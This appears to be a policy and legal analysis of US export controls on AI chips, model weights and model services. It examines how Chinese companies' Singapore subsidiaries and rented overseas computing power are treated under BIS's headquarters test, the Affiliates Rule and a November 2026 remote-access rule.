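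Exporters did not have to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025. That month, amid protests from industry and US allies, the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months but had no practical effect. BIS removed it in November 2026, noting that the rule had "never been enforced".

Morrison Foerster point out that BIS's November rule kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule that concern chips: a licence exception for manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of the rule that brings foreign-made chips under the EAR. The November rule kept nothing comparable for model weights.

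The weights of a closed American model are therefore still subject to the EAR, but no longer have their own entry on the control list. Unless another entry covers them, a developer could ordinarily send them to Singapore without a licence. The main exceptions depend on the user or the use, as when the buyer is on the Entity List or is a military intelligence agency. The government can also impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did for two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

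This applies even if the recipient is a subsidiary of Alibaba or Tencent. The headquarters test requires a licence for advanced chips, but it doesn't mention model weights. The law currently leaves much of the decision about sharing weights to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have strong commercial reasons not to hand their best weights to a competitor.

### How much the practical differences explain

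Governments also have practical reasons to concentrate on chips. The most advanced chips are scarce, and few companies can design or manufacture them. Chips are physical objects that have to pass through ports and warehouses, and they have technical specifications that officials can write into a rule. For example, ECCN 3A090 uses "total processing performance", a measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do, and the main threshold is 4,800.

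Officials can add up the processing performance of exported chips, but nobody could keep a similar tally of copies of a file. The Diffusion Rule would have limited licensed exports to each of many countries to a total of 790 million units of processing performance between 2025 and 2027. That is equivalent to about 165,000 chips that only just meet the main threshold, or fewer of the more powerful ones. BIS also planned to stop counting chips that broke or got lost.

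These differences are real, but they don't line up very well with what the law controls.

| What the seller provides | Can officials count it? | Can the seller stop its use later? | Do the EAR reach the sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, though smuggling makes the count unreliable | Rarely | Yes |
| Chip-design software that the customer installs | Copies are hard to track | Sometimes, if the software needs a licence key | Yes |
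| Model weights | Copies are very hard to track | No | Yes, but with no dedicated entry since November 2026 |
| A model service on a US server | Yes, through the seller's own billing records | Yes, by closing the account | Not ordinarily |

Weights and installed software are harder to track than chips, but the EAR cover both as items. A model service is in some ways the easiest of these to control, because the seller has to supply it again with every request, usually measures how much each customer uses, and can switch it off at any time. Ease of enforcement is therefore probably not the main reason the law controls weights but leaves out services.

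Models also resemble chips in having few major suppliers. Three American developers account for much of the market for the strongest closed models. Some of their customers are large and openly identified. Google knew it was supplying Chinese groups' subsidiaries in Singapore, and an official could find ByteDance's proposed $500 million contract with Microsoft about as easily as a chip shipment of the same value.

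Practical problems matter more for customers who hide their identity. A chip smuggler needs money, a shipping route and a company willing to take delivery. Someone seeking a model's answers may need only a false name and a payment card, and can open another account when the first one closes. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Answers also have no obvious equivalent of the 4,800 threshold for chips, because the same model might write a birthday message for one customer and find a security flaw for another.

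These are good reasons to expect some buyers to get around a control on model services, and they help explain why Washington started with chips in 2022. But they do not explain why a sale to a known subsidiary needs no licence today. That follows from the legal definitions, BIS's reading of them since 2009, and its decision in 2025 not to restrict API access.

The legal explanation also has a limit, because BIS can sometimes control a service indirectly by attaching a condition to an exported machine, as it did for remote use of certain computers before 2009. Its January 2026 rule on chips going to China, published in the Federal Register, similarly requires the company receiving the chips to screen its customers to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties. The November 2026 rule also works through chips. BIS (2026) described the rule's purpose as bringing protections on remote access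 closer to those on physical shipments.

This method depends on where the model runs. If an American developer serves a customer from a data centre in Singapore, both the chips and the weights have left the United States at some point, and BIS could set conditions on either. If the developer runs the model in Virginia instead, the customer gets the same answers, perhaps a fraction of a second later, but there may be no exported chip or copy of the weights to attach a condition to.

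## When a subsidiary is treated like its parent

Model services ordinarily need no export licence because of the kind of transaction involved, but the dispute over the Singapore sales is largely about the buyers. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary is legally a Singapore company, but it belongs to a group based in Hangzhou.

US export controls are inconsistent about which of these facts matters. BIS has looked at the parent since 2023 for advanced chips, but for the Entity List it has normally treated a subsidiary as a separate company, except for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025.

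### Four ways to identify a buyer

The simplest rules are based on place. They may apply to companies incorporated in a country or to goods for use there. These can give different results, because a company incorporated in Singapore may run its data centre in Malaysia. A seller can usually apply a rule based on destination by checking the delivery address. Such a rule covers every buyer in the country, including those unknown to the government, but not their subsidiaries abroad. It also covers companies that nobody particularly wanted to restrict, such as an American manufacturer's factory in China.

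A government can instead list companies by name. Officials can then choose companies for what they have done, wherever they are, and a seller only has to search the list for the customer's name. But officials have to find each company before they can list it, and a listed firm can register a new company under a new name much faster than several government departments can agree to list it.

An ownership test covers a set of restricted owners, usually taken from a list, and the companies they own. The usual threshold is half of the shares. The test covers a new subsidiary from its first day, even if no one in government has noticed it. But the seller has to find out who owns each customer, which may not be public, and a restricted firm can avoid the test by keeping its stake just below the threshold.

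A headquarters test depends on where the customer, or the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its head office, so it doesn't need a list of companies. A test aimed at China covers the foreign subsidiaries of every Chinese company, whatever the parent makes. It can miss a business in which several Chinese companies hold large stakes but none is the parent. A company may also be able to escape the test by moving its headquarters.

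Whether a rule covers Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary depends on the test the rule uses. A rule about sales to China does not cover it, and a list covers it only if the subsidiary itself is named. An ownership test covers it if Alibaba is on the list that the test uses. A headquarters test covers it because Alibaba is based in Hangzhou.

### The headquarters test for chips

The October 2022 chip controls were based mainly on destination and applied to China and Macau, so Chinese companies could still put restricted chips in data centres abroad. BIS added a headquarters test in October 2023 because, it said, Chinese companies could set up servers in other countries and continue to train their AI models there.

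Section 744.23(a)(3)(i) of the EAR, as BIS published it in 2024, requires a licence to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to any entity "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in," Macau or a country in Group D:5, which includes China. The text gives the example of a "PRC-headquartered cloud or data server provider" operating somewhere else. The requirement applies only if the seller has "knowledge", in the EAR's broad sense, of who the chips are for.

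The headquarters test worked alongside a wider licence requirement based on destination. BIS extended that requirement in 2023 from China and Macau to several dozen other countries because it worried that buyers there would pass chips on to China. The headquarters test covered the rest of the world, including close US allies. In Singapore, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary needed a licence to buy advanced chips, while a locally owned company did not.

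In countries where every buyer needed a licence, the buyer's parent also affected how BIS would review the application. BIS would presume approval for most buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries, but would presume denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China.

BIS also extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips to shipments anywhere in the world that involve a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent in any role, including as purchaser, intermediary or final recipient. A Chinese group cannot avoid the rule simply by having an unrelated firm sign the purchase order.

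The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips from § 744.23 to § 742.6, so BIS had to confirm in its May 2026 guidance that the test was still in force. BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect it. But BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing chips they already had, until further notice.

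After this guidance, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised sellers to investigate their customers' corporate structure and where those customers are headquartered. BIS then described the test as an existing requirement in its November 2026 rule, which also applies it to the customers of some data centres.

Section 744.23 does not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent company". This matters little for Alibaba, Baidu or Tencent, whose headquarters are well known, but much more for a company with offices in two countries or one whose largest shareholder owns 40%.

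The section also uses ownership to decide when BIS presumes approval. In the 2024 text, BIS would presume approval for buyers headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, unless a Chinese-headquartered company owned a majority of the buyer. The headquarters test therefore always depended partly on ownership.

### How the Entity List treats subsidiaries

The Entity List names particular companies, so BIS had to decide how to treat their subsidiaries. It traditionally applied the "legally distinct" standard. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), which replaced this standard for a time, explains how it worked.

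A company's branch is an office of the same legal person, even if it trades under another name, so the restrictions on a listed company also applied to its branches in the same country. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, which can own property and sign contracts, and the restrictions did not apply to it unless BIS listed it separately.

Suppose Zhipu, the Chinese model developer on the Entity List, set up a subsidiary in Singapore that BIS had not listed. An American supplier might need a licence to send an ordinary laptop to Zhipu but not to the subsidiary. But the supplier would need a licence to send the subsidiary an advanced chip, because the headquarters test applies whether or not anyone in the group is listed.

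The supplier could not safely ignore the connection, even for the laptop. BIS expected sellers to be careful with a listed company's subsidiaries, because a subsidiary might pass the goods on to its parent. But a subsidiary could mostly buy things freely for its own use.

BIS came to think that this standard made evasion too easy. A listed firm could create a new company abroad, and BIS then had to identify it and publish another rule adding it to the list. BIS did this frequently, but the firm could always create another company.

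### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

At the end of September 2025, BIS replaced the "legally distinct" standard with an ownership test called the Affiliates Rule. If one or more companies on the Entity List own at least 50% of a foreign company, the list's restrictions automatically apply to that company too. Exactly half is enough, although Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* describes the threshold as more than half.

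The Treasury has long used the same threshold for its sanctions. BIS adopted it partly because many exporters already had to check ownership for the Treasury, so the new rule would burden them less than an unfamiliar one.

BIS counts the stakes of different listed owners together. In its example, one listed company owns 35% of a business and another owns 15%, for a total of 50%. If the two owners face different restrictions, the stricter set applies to the business, even if it comes from the smaller shareholder. Otherwise a heavily restricted firm could get looser restrictions for its subsidiary by finding a less restricted partner.

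A stake below 50% does not trigger the rule, but BIS treats a significant minority stake, or directors who sit on both boards, as a red flag that the seller must investigate. BIS can also list such a company by name. If the seller knows that a listed company owns part of the buyer but doesn't know how much, the seller must find out, apply for a licence or find an exception that covers the sale.

A seller who ships without a licence required by the Affiliates Rule can be liable even if it made an honest mistake about who owns the customer. The rule is harsher in this respect than the headquarters test in § 744.23, which requires a licence if the seller has "knowledge" of who the chips are for.

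The government's free screening list would also become incomplete, because nobody in government has a full record of the companies that firms on the list own. BIS pointed to commercial databases as a partial solution.

BIS estimated that the rule would add only about 205 licence applications a year. That figure understates the burden, because sellers must also check customers who turn out not to need a licence. Thea Kendler, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, told Axios that companies would face much more checking even if they had nothing to do with China or a sensitive industry. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, which represents technology firms, warned that they could end up "chasing ownership records" while competitors in less regulated countries moved ahead. Kit Conklin, a former adviser to the House committee on China, thought the rule gave companies the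 clarity they needed and said industry had known it was coming.

The Affiliates Rule covers companies owned by firms on the Entity List, firms on BIS's separate list of military end users, and some firms under Treasury sanctions. It does not cover companies owned by firms on the Pentagon's 1260H list, so a 1260H listing would not bring the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu or Tencent under the rule, however large the parent's stake.

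The Affiliates Rule did not last long enough to show how well it worked. BIS (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. Even during the six weeks it was in force, a temporary licence allowed some sales to unlisted subsidiaries to continue. According to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, the suspension restored the legally distinct standard, under which Entity List restrictions generally apply only to listed companies.

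The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published that day, keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, BIS had not repealed the rule, so it will come back into force in January unless BIS acts again.

BIS's notice gives no policy reason for the extra two months. The most likely explanation is trade negotiations with China. Also on 9 November, China's commerce ministry extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The ministry linked the extension to the eighth round of trade talks with the United States. If the American suspension is part of the same bargain, whether subsidiaries count as part of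 their listed parents may depend more on those talks than on how often listed firms use subsidiaries to evade controls.

### Five buyers in Singapore

To compare these tests, suppose that Company A and Company B are both headquartered in China and on the Entity List, and that the buyer is a Singapore company that BIS has not listed. The table shows whether each control would apply to the buyer because of its owners or headquarters.

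| The buyer | Entity List now | Entity List under the Affiliates Rule | Headquarters test for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A owns 100% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company A owns 49% and a Singapore family owns 51% | No | No, but a red flag | Probably not |
| Companies A and B own 30% each and Singapore investors own 40% | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Company A owns 60% of a Hong Kong company, which owns 60% of a Cayman Islands company, which owns 60% of the buyer | No | Yes | Yes |
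| The buyer moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and has no listed owners | No | No | Depends on where its headquarters really is |

The last column leaves out the November 2026 licence requirement for Singapore, under which all five buyers need a licence for advanced chips. In a country without that requirement, whether they needed one would depend on the headquarters test.

If Company A owns 49% of the buyer, it is one percentage point short of the Affiliates Rule's 50% threshold. The Singapore family holds the majority, so the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent are probably in Singapore too. That could change if Company A had the right to appoint most of the directors. The Affiliates Rule still would not apply, because it is based on ownership, but a chip seller would have to consider whether Company A was really the parent.

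The identity of the other owner also matters. Suppose the remaining 51% belonged to a Beijing company that was not on any list. The Affiliates Rule would still not apply, because listed companies would own only 49%. But the headquarters test would apply, because the buyer's majority owner would be in Beijing.

Joint ventures are often owned 50-50. The Affiliates Rule covers a joint venture in which Company A owns 50%, but Anthropic's similar company policy applies only to ownership above 50%.

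If Companies A and B each own 30% of a buyer, their stakes add up to 60% under the Affiliates Rule, so the buyer is covered. If a supplier needs a licence to send anything to Company A, but needs one for Company B only for goods on the control list, it also needs a licence to send anything to the buyer.

The headquarters test has no similar provision for adding stakes together. It refers to an ultimate parent company, and neither shareholder appears to be one, since each holds only 30%. If the buyer's managers are in Singapore, the test probably does not apply, even though Chinese companies own most of the shares. BIS could argue that the two owners act together, but the wording gives a seller no clear way to predict this. A headquarters test is therefore not always stricter than an ownership test.

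In the fourth example, Company A owns 60% of a Hong Kong company, which owns 60% of a Cayman Islands company, which owns 60% of the buyer. Company A's economic share of the buyer is only about 22%, but the Affiliates Rule still covers the buyer because it applies the 50% threshold to each company in turn. The Hong Kong company is covered because Company A owns at least half of it. It then counts as a restricted owner itself, so the Cayman Islands company is covered too, and therefore so is the buyer.

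Suppose instead that Company A owned 40% of the Hong Kong company, which owned all of the Cayman Islands company, which owned all of the buyer. Company A's economic share would be 40%, almost twice as much as before, but the Affiliates Rule would not apply because the first link is below 50%. The rule works this way because a majority owner can usually control a company and use it to control the next one, while a shareholder with 40% of the first company may not be able to.

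Direct and indirect stakes can also combine. If Company A owned 40% of the buyer directly and 60% of a holding company that owned another 10% of the buyer, restricted owners would hold 50% in total and the rule would apply. The holding company's whole 10% counts, even though Company A owns only part of the holding company.

The headquarters test requires none of this arithmetic if it is clear which company is at the top. In the fourth example, the ultimate parent is Company A, which is headquartered in China. The chain only makes this harder to discover, especially if the holding companies' shareholders are not public.

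Suppose a Beijing software company with 500 employees sets up a new parent company in Singapore and moves its chief executive and 100 employees there, while the rest stay in Beijing. A seller would still need a licence to send advanced chips to the Beijing office because that office is in China. The headquarters test would require a licence to supply the Singapore office only if Beijing still counted as the company's headquarters.

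The seller has a good argument that the company has left China if its senior managers run the business from Singapore, but a weak one if the Singapore address is a small office and the managers are still in Beijing. § 744.23 is unclear about cases between these extremes. Under that section, however, BIS can notify a seller that sales to a particular customer require a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the chips will end up with a company the section restricts. Moving to Hong Kong would not help the company, since US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes.

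The move could cause a different problem if the original Beijing company were on the Entity List. The Affiliates Rule covers companies that a listed firm owns, but not companies that own the listed firm. A new Singapore parent could therefore buy goods that its listed Beijing subsidiary could not, until BIS listed the parent too. The parent's tie to a listed company would be a red flag, so the seller would have to check that the goods were not going to Beijing.

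### Why these tests do not stop the sale of a model service

A test of ownership or headquarters extends an existing restriction to more buyers, but not to more kinds of sale. Section 744.23 requires a licence to "export, reexport, or transfer" certain items, and the Affiliates Rule requires one for exports, reexports and transfers to a listed company's subsidiaries if the same transaction with the parent already needed one. Selling access to a model on the developer's own servers is ordinarily not an export, reexport or transfer.

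If the Affiliates Rule comes back into force in January 2027, an American supplier might need a licence to send a laptop to Zhipu's imaginary subsidiary in Singapore. An American developer could still ordinarily sell the subsidiary access to a model without a licence, even though Zhipu is on the Entity List and owns all of the subsidiary's shares. US export controls would allow the same sale to Zhipu itself, so Zhipu would not need the subsidiary to get around them.

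The rule's return might matter for outputs that are themselves items, such as finished computer programs. The unsettled question of who exports them would then arise for the subsidiary as well as for Zhipu. But this would affect only those outputs, not access to the model.

Adding model weights to the headquarters test would not stop the sale either, because Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary could keep using the model through an API without receiving the weights.

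Treasury sanctions show that the 50% test can work for services. When the Treasury blocks a company, it prohibits Americans from nearly all dealings with that company's property, not just from sending it goods. An American developer would therefore generally need the Treasury's permission to sell a model service to a Singapore business half-owned by a blocked company. BIS's Affiliates Rule uses the same threshold and adds up shares in much the same way, but applies to a narrower set of transactions.

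If the government required a licence to sell model services to customers in China, but went only by the customer's location, the Singapore sales would remain legal. To stop them, a restriction would have to cover the service and identify the buyer by something other than its address. The Affiliates Rule would be a poor choice for this purpose, because being on the 1260H list does not put a company on the Entity List. The headquarters test would cover the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, along with those of Chinese companies that the US government has never accused of anything.

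## Rented computing power and the rule of November 2026

The headquarters test stopped Chinese groups from buying advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries, but not from renting the same chips in somebody else's data centre. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies the test to renting too. It may also cover some model services, depending on how one interprets a few of its words.

### How Chinese companies rented chips abroad

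In a typical deal, a non-Chinese data-centre operator buys the chips and installs them in a country such as Malaysia. A Chinese company then pays to use them, and its engineers send programs and data over the network. No chip goes to a company with a Chinese parent, so the headquarters test did not apply. BIS had also said since 2009 that supplying computing power this way was not an export. A Singapore data-centre executive quoted by TechSpot called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware without breaking US rules.

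Some of these deals were very large. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion agreement that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips of the same Blackwell generation in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. ByteDance planned to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). Many Chinese customers in the region have reserved computing power for five to seven years.

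Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. Tan thinks this probably happens, but there is much less evidence of it. Chinese companies may prefer data centres elsewhere because the US government can more easily collect intelligence on what they do in American ones.

### How much computing power they rent

Nobody has published a reliable count of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Cloud companies do not disclose how much of their capacity Chinese customers use, and the usual tallies of chips in China, such as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, leave out this rented computing power.

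*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimated that China was renting between 670,000 and 9 million "H100-equivalents" of US computing power through the cloud. This unit expresses a chip's top speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100.

For the upper figure, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main American chip suppliers sold from 2022 to 2025. Excluding chips that went to China or to companies that don't provide cloud services left 16 million. Subtracting what the leading US AI developers use left 11 million, and sorting through the smaller owners left about 9 million available to rent. The upper figure would be right only if Chinese companies were renting all of these, which King considers far out of line with what journalists have reported.

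The lower figure is the sum of the deals in those press reports. King thinks the true amount is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. But the figure could be too low, because some deals never become public, or too high, because some of the reported capacity may not have been running yet.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached a higher figure by a different method. It assigned a range of possible sizes to each known project, added a multiplier for undiscovered ones, and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values from these ranges. The median was about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The multiplier is necessarily a guess, and both estimates rely on some of the same reporting, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

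King calculated that renting 670,000 H100-equivalents would increase China's computing power by more than 60%. This implies that Chinese companies have no more than about 1.1 million without renting. ChinaTalk estimates that they have about 1.8 million, including chips made in China and smuggled ones. If so, renting 670,000 would add only about 37%. The rented computing power in ChinaTalk's own higher estimate would add about 57%.

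These percentages don't account for differences in how useful the computing power is. Rented chips are often newer than those Chinese companies can buy legally, and it is uncertain how well Chinese-made chips meet their specifications. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of delays in sending data over long distances. But the chips in a training cluster mostly exchange data with one another, so the engineers' distance from them matters little.

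### What section 744.24 requires

The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to send chips to a data centre that will provide Chinese companies with a lot of computing power, but it does not make renting out a chip an export.

According to BIS's summary of the section, a supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing power "to or for" a company that falls under the headquarters test, such as Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. The requirement covers "direct or indirect access" to that power.

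The control covers advanced chips under 3A090, computers containing them under 4A090, and certain related products, software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Morrison Foerster points out that the usual exemption for foreign-made products with little American content does not apply, so a supplier can't avoid the control by building a few American chips into a larger foreign machine.

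"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that BIS also uses to decide which chips to control. An operator must add up what it provides across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to operate as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. It therefore cannot stay under the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among linked sites.

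A Chinese company might still rent a smaller number of chips from each of several unrelated operators. Having the same customer would not by itself link those sites. But training one large model across separate sites is harder than training it in one cluster, so this would be more useful for running models or for smaller projects.

The control can also apply after the chips have arrived. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and later rents them to ByteDance, BIS treats the rental as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips stay in the same racks. The operator or owner has to apply, even if it bought the chips second-hand.

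Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new chips is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand, but a weaker one if the operator already has all the chips it needs.

Operators also can't be sure how BIS will treat what they did before November. Morrison Foerster call the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia told its customers the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

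BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, so the rule does not ban renting. It also makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which products or videos to show people online. BIS says these don't pose the same threat to national security.

ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommending videos, could benefit a great deal from the exception. But it might use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. An operator relying on the exception would need to know what the customer was running. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor this, although they have the technical means.

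The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027 and could revise it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

### How many chips reach the threshold

A chip's TPP is the maximum number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. If the chip can handle several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the results.

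An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A customer with 758 H100s therefore exceeds the threshold of 12 million. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units of TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 each, which would put the threshold at about 760 chips.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that a B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, so roughly 300 B200s would be enough. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips come to about seven and a half times the threshold. ByteDance's planned 36,000 were to come in 500 systems of 72 chips each, and five of those systems would exceed the threshold.

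The threshold is well below the computing power a company needs to train a leading model from scratch. Tan says even INF Tech's chips were enough only to fine-tune such a model, and that training a new one would take orders of magnitude more. BIS has therefore set the threshold low enough to cover many ordinary business uses.

TPP measures capacity rather than use over time. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend has access to the same TPP as one that rents them for five years, but can do far less with them.

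### Does a model service provide computing power?

Suppose a US developer runs its model in a Malaysian data centre, and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary uses the model through an API. The subsidiary never controls the chips, but they perform a great deal of computation for it. If that computation counts as providing computing power "to or for" the subsidiary, a supplier could need a licence to send chips to the data centre.

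The wording supports a good argument that API access does count. If BIS had meant only renting, it would hardly have needed the word "for", because a landlord provides machines *to* a tenant. "For" better describes a model developer, which uses machines on a customer's behalf. The phrase "direct or indirect access" also supports this reading, because an API customer benefits from the chips through the developer's software.

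BIS also says it wants to prevent the use of chips at a level suitable for the "training or running of advanced SI models" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI). A developer that answers a customer's requests is running a model. Since BIS made an express exception for recommender systems but apparently none for model services, a lawyer could argue that it meant the rule to cover model services.

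On the other side, section 744.24 is about access to computing power, and an API customer ordinarily gets access to a model. Similarly, someone who pays for a translation does not rent the translator's computer, even if the translator uses it for the whole job. The API customer cannot choose what program the chips run or use them to train a model of its own design.

BIS's explanation of the rule also mostly describes renting. Its press release refers to remote access to "chips and servers" and to "remote computing arrangements", and the rule's summary mentions concern about Chinese companies using American chips to train advanced models. The word "for" may also be meant only to cover operators that rent chips to an intermediary acting for a Chinese company or run a training job on the company's instructions.

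The recommender exception supports the broad reading less than it first appears to, because it makes sense even if the rule covers only renting. A company such as ByteDance can rent chips and run its own recommender system on them. The exception therefore does not imply that the rule would otherwise cover every online service that runs on advanced chips.

The broad reading could cover chatbots, translation, image editing and many other kinds of software that run on advanced chips. When BIS imposed controls on model weights in January 2025, it stated expressly that it was placing no new restrictions on API access. If it had since decided to restrict that access, it would probably have said so as clearly. Supporters of the broad reading could answer that BIS knew how to protect APIs and did not repeat the assurance in its summary.

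Law firms' descriptions of the rule don't settle whether it covers only rented machines or also finished software. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule does not "entirely upend" BIS's earlier position on cloud services, but "materially narrows" the exclusion. That exclusion came from opinions on both rented machines and finished software, so narrowing it need not affect both. Morrison Foerster describe the rule as a control on data centres that provide "remote access" to Chinese customers, which best fits renting machines but could also describe an API.

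BIS's older opinions may also be a poorer guide than usual. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the people who chose the words "to or for" may not have had BIS's earlier distinctions in mind.

The narrow reading seems somewhat more natural for an ordinary API that thousands of customers share. The broad reading is much more plausible if a cloud company reserves a group of chips to run a model for one Chinese customer, because that customer has a definite amount of computing capacity, even though it still can't choose the program. Fine-tuning is also closer to renting than ordinary API use is, since the customer supplies the data and pays for chips to train a model on it.

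Neither reading affects a model that runs in the United States. The licence requirement depends on an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, although *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the rule as applying to a data centre "anywhere". A sale of chips between two American companies for use in Virginia meets none of these conditions. Tan made the same point about renting before the rule came out, and warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent American ones. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which could cover both.

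### Measuring the use of a shared service

If the broad reading is right, the seller also has to work out how much computing power it provides to each Chinese customer. This is easy when the customer rents whole machines. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that cloud companies can already track this usage through their ordinary billing.

A model service is more complicated because customers share the chips. Each request typically goes to a small group of chips that holds a copy of the model, and that group may be processing other customers' requests at once. Over a day, one customer's requests may go to every group in the building without occupying any of them for long.

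Imagine that a developer runs its model on 10,000 H100s in Malaysia. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary accounts for 5% of the work on average and 10% in the busiest hour. The developer could count the subsidiary's share in at least four ways:

| What the developer counts | H100s | TPP | Over 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved for the subsidiary | 0 | 0 | No |
| Its average share of the work | 500 | 7.9 million | No |
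| Its share in the busiest hour | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes |
| Every chip that might handle its requests | 10,000 | 158 million | Yes |

Counting every chip would put almost any customer of a large service over the threshold, even one that asks a single question a day, while a huge customer with no reserved chips would stay at zero if only those counted. The customer's share of the chips in the busiest hour is probably the best fit for a threshold based on capacity. However, a seller would know that share only afterwards, and the knowledge test applies when the chips are supplied or their use changes.

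API customers usually pay by the amount of text they send and receive, not by the chip. A developer can convert an amount of text into a number of chips if it knows how much text each group of chips handles. But that conversion depends on the model, the length of the requests and how many requests the chips process at once, so an outside inspector would have to rely heavily on the developer's own figures.

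Prices give a rough idea of which customers might cross the threshold. In late November 2026, an hour on one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $7.19, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, renting 300 of them for a year would cost about $19 million. ByteDance was discussing a deal with Microsoft worth roughly $500 million. Even if ByteDance spent that over a year and only a tenth of it paid for chip time, the money would rent nearly 800 chips running continuously, more than enough to cross the threshold. Whether section 744.24 covered the deal would then depend on whether the broad reading is right and where Microsoft ran the models.

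BIS's summary also leaves unclear whether a seller should add up the computing power used by all its Chinese customers. One passage refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in China and another to "companies". If Alibaba and Tencent each used 8 million units of TPP at the same site, only their combined use would be over the threshold.

### Singapore and the other four countries

The rule's other main change is to require a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means illegally passing the chips on, which a company does not do by renting them out. The requirement therefore applies whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers.

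Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files the required reports, which Stan describes as monthly. So an American cloud company can equip its own data centre in Singapore without a licence under this part of the rule. But the supplier would still need a licence under section 744.24 if it knew the data centre would provide Chinese groups with computing power above the threshold.

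The rule's first practical effect may have been wider than the rule itself. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers were told to do the same.

In response, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that Singapore could help American officials check how companies there use advanced chips (Tham 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). He said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would take "clear and firm" action against businesses that used the country to get around them.

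Singapore had allowed such a check before. In June 2025 BIS inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Wong also pointed out that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in 2025 but only 1% of the chips were used there, because most shipments recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries. Wong expected Singapore to lose some of this trade but thought the loss manageable, and was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centres use. The same day, Singapore's digital minister and the head of BIS agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology.

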